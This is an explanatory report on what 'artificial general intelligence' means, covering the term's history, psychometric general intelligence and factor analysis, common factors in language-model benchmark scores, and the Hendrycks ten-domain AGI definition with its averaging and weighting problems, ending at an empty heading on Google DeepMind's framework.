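# Artificial general intelligence as a goal, and what counts as general intelligence

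## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, say their goal is to build such a system. Fortune (2026) put the combined market value of the companies pursuing AGI at more than $1 trillion, but called the term "stubbornly amorphous". Some computer scientists avoid the term, arguing that AGI can't be measured because nobody has defined it.

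People who use the term mostly share the rough idea but disagree on how many tasks a system must perform, how well, and compared with whom. This disagreement matters outside academia. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Pei Wang called it impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition in use. When executives of OpenAI and Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, they named neither a definition nor a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) tried to fill that gap.

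### The founding aim and the narrow successes

The aim of building general intelligence is as old as the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for funding to run a summer project at Dartmouth College, and McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the application. They based their case on the conjecture, quoted by Bender (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has also reread the proposal, finds it ambitious. McCarthy, for instance, wanted computers to use human language. The four conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but they thought the main obstacle was that people did not yet know how to program them well enough.

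Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, is more sceptical of the same document. She argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, grouping varied problems under a name that would appeal to a funder and keep some distance from the rival programme of cybernetics. In her view, the term has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. That seems a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't change how broad the stated aim was.

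The founders of AI expected quick results. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". When such machines did not appear, funders lost patience, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided the phrase "human-level" for fear of looking like dreamers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who kept pursuing the goal, recalls in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

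Specialisation did work. A system that performs well in one domain but cannot carry the ability elsewhere is usually called narrow AI, and some narrow systems have outperformed the best humans. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo later had similar success at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human scientist. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes such programs as a narrow kind of superhuman intelligence. As "AI" came to cover such systems, researchers who still meant the aim of 1955 needed another term.

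Accounts differ on why researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that people who felt projects like Deep Blue had narrowed the field were using the new term to try to get back to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as "a pejorative" that separated colleagues doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games, although some of the work on games later moved the whole field forward. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, gives a third account, in which AGI is another case of people demanding more each time a machine meets the last demand. The history fits Mitchell's account better. The field's founders had asked for breadth forty years before Deep Blue's first win, so the demand for generality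 was not new, although particular tests of it have come and gone.

### Two coinages

The phrase first appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, argued that molecule-sized factories able to copy themselves would set off an arms race that deterrence could not stabilise. He argued that AI could create the same danger, because the need for people limits the scale of industry and armies, and machines that could replace people would remove that limit. He therefore defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and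 planning a battle. The systems need not copy the brain or be conscious.

Few AI researchers seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper. The term was coined again independently a few years later, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts at broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. They had been using "Real AI", but Goertzel told MIRI in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that this was "too edgy" because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so" and recalls that he didn't love the phrase but liked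 it better than the alternatives. A few years afterwards, somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper.

In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguish their field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence "in the short term". The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book requires a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and to be able both to solve many kinds of complex problems in many settings and to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

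These are different ideas. Gubrud's machine is a substitute worker or soldier, and it need not understand itself. Goertzel and Pennachin describe something closer to an independent mind, without mentioning human beings. A system could meet either description and fail the other. For example, tireless, obedient machines that could replace people in every job but learn nothing new after leaving the factory might meet Gubrud's description, but would not meet the one in the 2007 book.

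Goertzel has criticized every word of the name. The objection to "general" is that any real intelligence will be better at some kinds of problems than at others, and Goertzel's answer is that generality comes in degrees. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea altogether. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Gopnik told Scientific American, adding that AGI is little more than a good marketing slogan. Gopnik argues that mental abilities involve trade-offs. Young children learn fast and flexibly, for example, and this makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against any system that would be ideal for every problem, but a weaker one against a standard based on people, who have the same trade-offs and still cope with a very wide range of tasks.

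### Narrow AI, superintelligence, consciousness and "strong AI"

These terms place AI systems on two scales, which public debate often merges. One is breadth, with narrow AI at one end and AGI towards the other. The other is level, meaning how well a system performs its tasks. Musser's example of a system high on level but low on breadth is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models were the reverse, barely articulate but able to attempt almost any subject.

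Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people, or than large organisations of people, across nearly all domains. Many who want AGI expect superintelligence to follow. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Gubrud thought in 1997 that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since the machine would not tire, would run on much faster components and could be copied instead of needing twenty years of education. One can accept the definition of AGI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

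The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing statute. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so an ordinary chess program counts as a Super Intelligence under the order. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. This report uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense.

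Consciousness is also a separate matter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people who say "AGI" either mean superintelligence or are wondering whether the machine has a soul. None of the definitions above requires experience or feeling, and Gubrud explicitly said consciousness was not required. A system might do everything a person can do without being conscious. Consciousness may turn out to be necessary for such abilities, but that would need to be shown and does not follow from the term.

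Goertzel and Pennachin also decided against "strong AI", the phrase that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using at the time for roughly the same idea. Philosophers already used it for the thesis that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind, which John Searle had stated in order to attack. AGI, by contrast, refers to what a machine can do. The editors also thought it seemed rude to call Deep Blue "weak", as the contrast with "strong" implied.

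### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why a model can answer questions, translate and write code. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools and memory. Most current agents are built around a language model.

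The harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during use or testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

### Four choices behind every definition

Anyone who defines general intelligence has to settle four matters, openly or by default:

- what to measure: how well the system performs, how well it learns, or how it works inside
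- which tasks to include
- the comparator, meaning the person or group against which to measure the system
- what counts as one system

Whether Deep Blue or a ten-year-old who knows the rules of chess counts as more intelligent depends on the tasks and the measure. If the only task is chess and the measure is performance, Deep Blue is the most intelligent player of 1997 and the child ranks far below it. If the tasks are those of an ordinary school day, such as reading a story, working out fractions, patching up a quarrel and finding the way to the gym, Deep Blue can do none of them except play at the chess club. If the tasks are board games and the measure is learning, the child again does better. Given the rules of a game new to both, the child will be playing passably by the end of the lunch break, while Deep Blue cannot start, because its designers built it only for chess.

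The choice of comparison group hardly affects the assessment of Deep Blue, which beats both novices and champions, but it determines the assessment of the child, who is quite normal compared with classmates and well behind adults. The assessment also depends on what counts as part of the system. IBM's engineers adjusted Deep Blue between games of its match with Kasparov. If they are included, the system can read Shakespeare and, given some months, learn a new game. Similarly, the child can beat Deep Blue at chess if a phone counts as part of the child.

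Real disputes about AGI often come down to one of these choices. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole internet first; it would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. Both are discussing much the same machines, but Agüera y Arcas judges them by what they can do and Bach by how much data they needed to learn it. Burnell and colleagues explicitly choose performance, and their framework leaves open how a system achieves it. Mitchell worries about such measures because a good score on a test made for people, such as the bar exam, may not distinguish flexible ability from recall of the training data.

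The tasks used to define AGI have changed over time, with little announcement. Gubrud's list included mines and airplanes, and a test often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asks a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says that as robots continued to struggle with objects, the common definitions dropped physical tasks. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could meet that last definition without being able to pass the coffee test. OpenAI's charter uses another criterion, "economically valuable work".

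Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system above the median on every ability they list would match at least half the sample on each ability, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. A ten-year-old would probably fall below the median on most of the list, but nobody would conclude that the child lacks general intelligence. This suggests that the comparison measures attainment as well as generality. A machine could fall short because it has attained too little, like the child, or because its abilities are too narrow, like Deep Blue's.

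What counts as part of the system can change a score more than a new model would. The AGI Society cites results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because the components are getting harder to separate and partly because people don't use a bare model. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

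## General ability in human psychology

Psychologists were debating general intelligence in people long before anyone tried to build it, and they gave the term a statistical meaning that AI researchers seldom intend. The debate goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman examined children's school grades. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, he found that children who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others.

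People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

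### Extracting a common factor

Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, visual puzzles and digit span, which means repeating a list of digits from memory. Their scores correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
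| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few unobserved quantities could account for such a table. With a single factor, each person has one unobserved value, $g$, and a score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here the loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly scores on the test depend on $g$, and $e_i$ is everything that affects that test alone, including luck. If the $e$ terms are unrelated to $g$ and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the correlations. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit span.

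A fourth test is needed to check whether one factor fits, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. Using digit span in place of puzzles gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35, which is 0.64 again, so one factor fits. Real data never fit this exactly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations.

A squared loading is the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor accounts for. The average here is 43.5%, within the 40 to 50% that g usually accounts for in people. More than half of the variation is therefore specific to each test, and plenty of people are good at puzzles and bad at remembering digits.

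Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, without accounting for $e$ separately. This always gives a higher percentage. For this table, the first component captures 57% of the variation.

### Three explanations of the same table

Spearman thought that a single underlying ability, g, caused the correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g predicts school results, job performance and even longevity, so there is a good practical case for taking it seriously. But a number can be a good predictor without being a cause. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast temperature with an economic index. Factor-analysing the readings of several mediocre thermometers yields temperature, which causes the readings.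 An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any of them. They object to g as a cause mainly because a century of research has produced no agreement on what it is.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that there might be no such cause. Each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose the mind has 100 equally important processes, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in any other. Vocabulary draws on a random 64 of them, arithmetic on 49, puzzles on 36 and digit span on 25. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share 31.36 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 0.56. The same calculation gives the other five correlations in the table. A population in which nobody has any general ability can therefore produce the same table, and factor analysis will extract a g from it.

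Van der Maas's own explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow harder arguments, and following arguments is a good way to pick up words. The model borrows its equations from ecology, where they describe species that benefit one another:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

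The level of ability $i$ is $x_i$, and $a_i$ is its growth rate. $K_i$ is the ceiling it would reach without help from other abilities. This ceiling depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum M_{ij}x_j$, so each person's final vocabulary depends partly on their reasoning, and vice versa. If two abilities help each other with strength $c$, and their ceilings are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their final correlation is $2c/(1+c^2)$. A $c$ of only 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.38.

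### Evidence that could separate them

More results from a single round of testing won't settle whether g or mutualism explains the correlations between abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations. The two models differ in how abilities develop. Under mutualism, abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning directly affect each other's growth, but if g alone explains the correlations, they have no direct effect on each other.

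Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these changes far better than a g model, and better than Raymond Cattell's investment theory, in which reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge does not improve reasoning. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* extends the result to ages 7 to 13, with a different reasoning test and a sample that included children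 with language disorder.

This is fairly good evidence that mutualism is part of the explanation, but nobody in these studies changed one ability to see what happened to the other. A good school might improve both. Noise in the test scores could also produce the result, because somebody who had a bad day on the first reasoning test will tend to have a better vocabulary than that score suggests, and will also "gain" more at the retest. A stronger test would be to give extra vocabulary lessons to randomly chosen children and see whether their reasoning improved. Van der Maas and colleagues concede that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities, but reply that mutualism needs only weak and sparse interactions. This is true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

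If Thomson was right, narrower tests should correlate less, because they have less in common. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, while scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks are obviously related. Van der Maas and colleagues aren't sure those findings are robust, and think all three explanations may be partly right.

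### The three layers of CHC theory

Whatever causes the correlations, some are stronger than others. Two vocabulary tests will correlate more with each other than either does with a test of mental rotation. Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is a map of human abilities that psychologists built from such clusters, and it has three layers. General ability, g, is at the top. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, and below those are many narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, for example, is a broad ability, and reasoning with quantities is one of the narrow abilities under it. Ilić and Gignac list seven broad abilities that researchers study most:

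| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | completing a pattern of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | knowledge that a culture values | defining words |
| Short-term memory | holding information for up to about a minute | digit span |
| Visual processing | perceiving and manipulating images | mental rotation |
| Quantitative knowledge | mathematical facts and procedures | arithmetic |
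| Processing speed | doing simple things quickly | telling apart two briefly shown shapes |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | questions about a passage |

The map is useful even to people who doubt that g is real, because it lists abilities to test, and designers of some AI tests have used it for that purpose. But its structure comes from human data, and a machine's abilities might not cluster in the same way.

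### Differences between minds and the breadth of one mind

The general factor describes differences between people. As van der Maas and colleagues stress, one factor across a population does not imply that each brain has a single general-intelligence module. It also does not imply that any member of the population has general intelligence. If a hundred pocket calculators with batteries in various states of decay were tested on addition, multiplication and square roots, the ones with fresh batteries would do best on everything. A single factor would account for nearly all the variance, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

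General ability can also exist without g. A thousand identical copies of a machine that could do any job would all get the same scores, so there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g. Factor analysis misses much of what makes human minds general for the same reason. Nearly everyone can hold a conversation, recognise a friend and plan a trip to the shops, and abilities that hardly vary contribute hardly anything to g.

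Some psychologists would rather redefine AGI. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal, by Gignac and a co-author, to use the term for a positive manifold among AI systems (positive correlations between their scores on different tests) instead of for a human level of ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to their number. This usage is consistent with a century of psychology, but a population of systems that are all weak could qualify. OpenAI and Google DeepMind want a machine that can do many things, and a positive manifold is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

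### Common factors in language models

A common factor among language models would be worth knowing about because a model's score on one benchmark would then help predict its scores on others. To look for one, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did this for 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, but three factors (comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next piece of text) described the scores better than one. They concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Models trained by their developers to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which would be hard to explain with a single ability. The statistical fit was poor, though, as they had expected with so few models, and the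 three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

Larger samples have tended to give one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and 12 tests, and found an average correlation of 0.73. Their data fit a general factor plus one smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading, but did not fit the structure they had expected from CHC theory, which has four broad abilities beneath a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind ten widely used benchmarks, all with loadings above 0.76. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete results on the five main ones. The largest study, Kearns's master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), covers 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles.

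| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by the first principal component |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests have in common, by the largest factor |

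The last column mixes different measures. Krakauer's 90% comes from principal component analysis, which gives higher figures, and Kearns's 72% leaves out the variance specific to each test. Even so, the factor looks stronger in models than in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest some ordinary reasons for this. Benchmarks often have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired, so their scores contain less noise. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also all verbal or mathematical, with nothing on spatial ability, memory span or speed. People's scores on the verbal parts of one standard intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so similar content probably accounts for some of the gap.

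### Release date, size and training data

Newer models are better at almost everything, and this alone would produce a common factor. A sample that mixed five-year-olds with adults would show a very strong g for the same reason. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. So release date explains part of the common factor, but most of it remains.

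Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as laboratories specialise. The first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. Each group had only seven models, which is too few to show much. Krakauer also reports that after removing the common factor, the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24, as if models gained one ability at the expense of another. Most of this effect comes from the calculation itself. The five tests load almost equally on the component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average score, and the five differences that remain must sum to zero. Random data treated the same way would give an average correlation of about −0.25.

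Model size is a more plausible explanation for the general factor. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters. Kearns tested the explanation by predicting each score from size and then correlating the parts of the scores that size didn't predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the leading factor, fell by a fifth. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for scale.

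The results support a weaker conclusion. An average correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, and size predicted less than half of the variation in Kearns's dominant factor. Kearns's preferred statistical model added size and also allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In that model, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, so the curve was responsible for the split. Even if size did cause the dominant factor, the factor would still exist, because larger models might be better at many things due to size giving them something of general use.

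Parameter counts also leave out a lot, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. The remaining possible cause is training data, which Krakauer mentions but does not test. Training text covers the subject matter of nearly every benchmark, so a model that has absorbed more of it will do better on nearly all of them, though text that every model has learned from cannot explain why some models are better than others. This explanation would be a version of Thomson's theory, with pieces of text in place of mental processes.

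Burnell and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of training text and any of their three factors, but the amounts they knew about ranged only from 180 billion to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the estimates were very uncertain. A proper test, similar to the experiment with vocabulary lessons, would be to train models of the same size on different mixtures of text, giving some much more computer code, for example, and others more history. If the extra code improved only the programming scores, today's common factor would probably come from developers adding more of everything at once. If it also improved the answers about history, the models would have gained something more general from the code.

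## Tests of the full range of human mental abilities

CHC theory provides a checklist of abilities for testing whether a machine has general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to define AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors". They also exclude economic value, since a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

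### Ten domains with ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten domains from the broad abilities in CHC theory and gave each a maximum of ten points. A system with all 100 would count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
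| Reading and writing | find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a story read two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
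| Visual processing | say which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a text as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so people can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and different graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on an existing benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, partly because companies sometimes train their models on very similar questions. Rephrasing the questions slightly is one way to detect such training.

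GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 17 came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing. Neither model could store lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mix of very high and very low scores "jagged". They think long-term memory may be the biggest bottleneck, because a system without it has to relearn its context in every conversation.

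In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only these two models. GPT-5 is now old, so its 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

### Pass marks

Most of the points depend on pass marks, so scores rise in jumps. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions with its search tool switched off. A model that hallucinates on 6% of them gets zero, the same as one that hallucinates on 60%. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at every task on the list, including mental rotation and reading charts. In visual perception, proficiency at one of the five tasks earns two of the four points. A system that scores zero may therefore still have some of the ability being tested.

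Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. For induction, they require a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of patterns of shapes, which nine in ten people don't reach. The mathematics includes competition algebra and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, and that a college degree isn't enough. So most graduates would fail this test of general intelligence, even though they are well-educated adults in the everyday sense. Burnell and colleagues criticize this and earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

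### Averaging a jagged profile

Adding up the domain scores allows a strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence does not work this way, because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine whose worst components limit its power. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

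Fourati's alternative uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, $p$. For $n$ domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. The lower $p$ is, the more a weak domain lowers the result, and as $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the score of the weakest domain.

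Take a system that scores 90% in five domains and 10% in the other five. Because the two halves are the same size, two numbers are enough for the calculation:

- arithmetic mean: (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%
- geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30%
- harmonic mean: 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18%

A system with 50% in every domain would get 50% on all three. To avoid having to pick one exponent, Fourati averages $M_p$ over every value from −1 to 1:

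$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

This comes to about 31.5% for the uneven system and 50% for the even one. Fourati then applied the measure to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

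Fourati also applied the measure to the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, vision and other skills. Models with similar average scores differed a good deal in coherence.

In support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. I wouldn't expect these numbers to match, since the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and an easier set would have favoured the arithmetic mean.

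The zeros are a more serious problem. One zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. Replacing the zero with 1% would give about 39%. The coherence score has the same weakness. If GPT-5 passed a single one-point test of long-term memory, such as recalling the gist of a short story, its total would rise by one point, but its coherence would roughly double, from 24% to nearly 50%. A system that remembers one kind of thing still has most of its amnesia, though Fourati could reply that the first improvement to a bottleneck ought to count for a lot. The measure is also most sensitive to scores near zero, where the data are crudest, because a zero only means that the system missed the pass mark.

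Strict averaging also handles disability poorly. An adult who has been deaf from birth and gets full marks for everything else would lose ten points for auditory processing and two for auditory working memory. The total would be 88%, the coherence score about 37%, and the true geometric mean zero. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories is much more disabling than deafness, yet every mean in the family weights the two losses equally because it depends only on the scores, not on which domains they belong to.

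Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that whether one ability may offset another depends on what the system is used for. In legal research, skill with numbers does not make up for citing a case that doesn't exist. Averaging the scores differently can't settle that question. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total, which seems the better remedy. Fourati also accepts that no single number is enough.

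### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because nobody knows whether on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests as strongly in machines as it does in people. If it does, giving it more weight might be justified. They concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the results depend on the choice.

Weighting domains equally can still favor some abilities over others, depending on how abilities are divided into domains. Memory counts for 30 points because it is split into three domains, while reasoning is a single domain and counts for ten. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also uses domains from CHC theory in its generality score, but gives half of the total to sensory and motor abilities, on the grounds that thinking has its roots in perception and action. Hendrycks and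 colleagues leave out motor skills.

The choice of weights affects how close a system seems to be to AGI. Counting the three memory domains twice would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 50%, and counting knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics twice would raise it to 66%. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain.

Reynolds adds that a common scale from 0 to 100 doesn't make the units equal. Five more points in law and five in mathematics need not be the same amount of improvement. For the same reason, GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it has come 57% of the way to AGI. The remaining points might take longer than the first 57, or a good solution to memory might add them all at once.

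### Google DeepMind's framework

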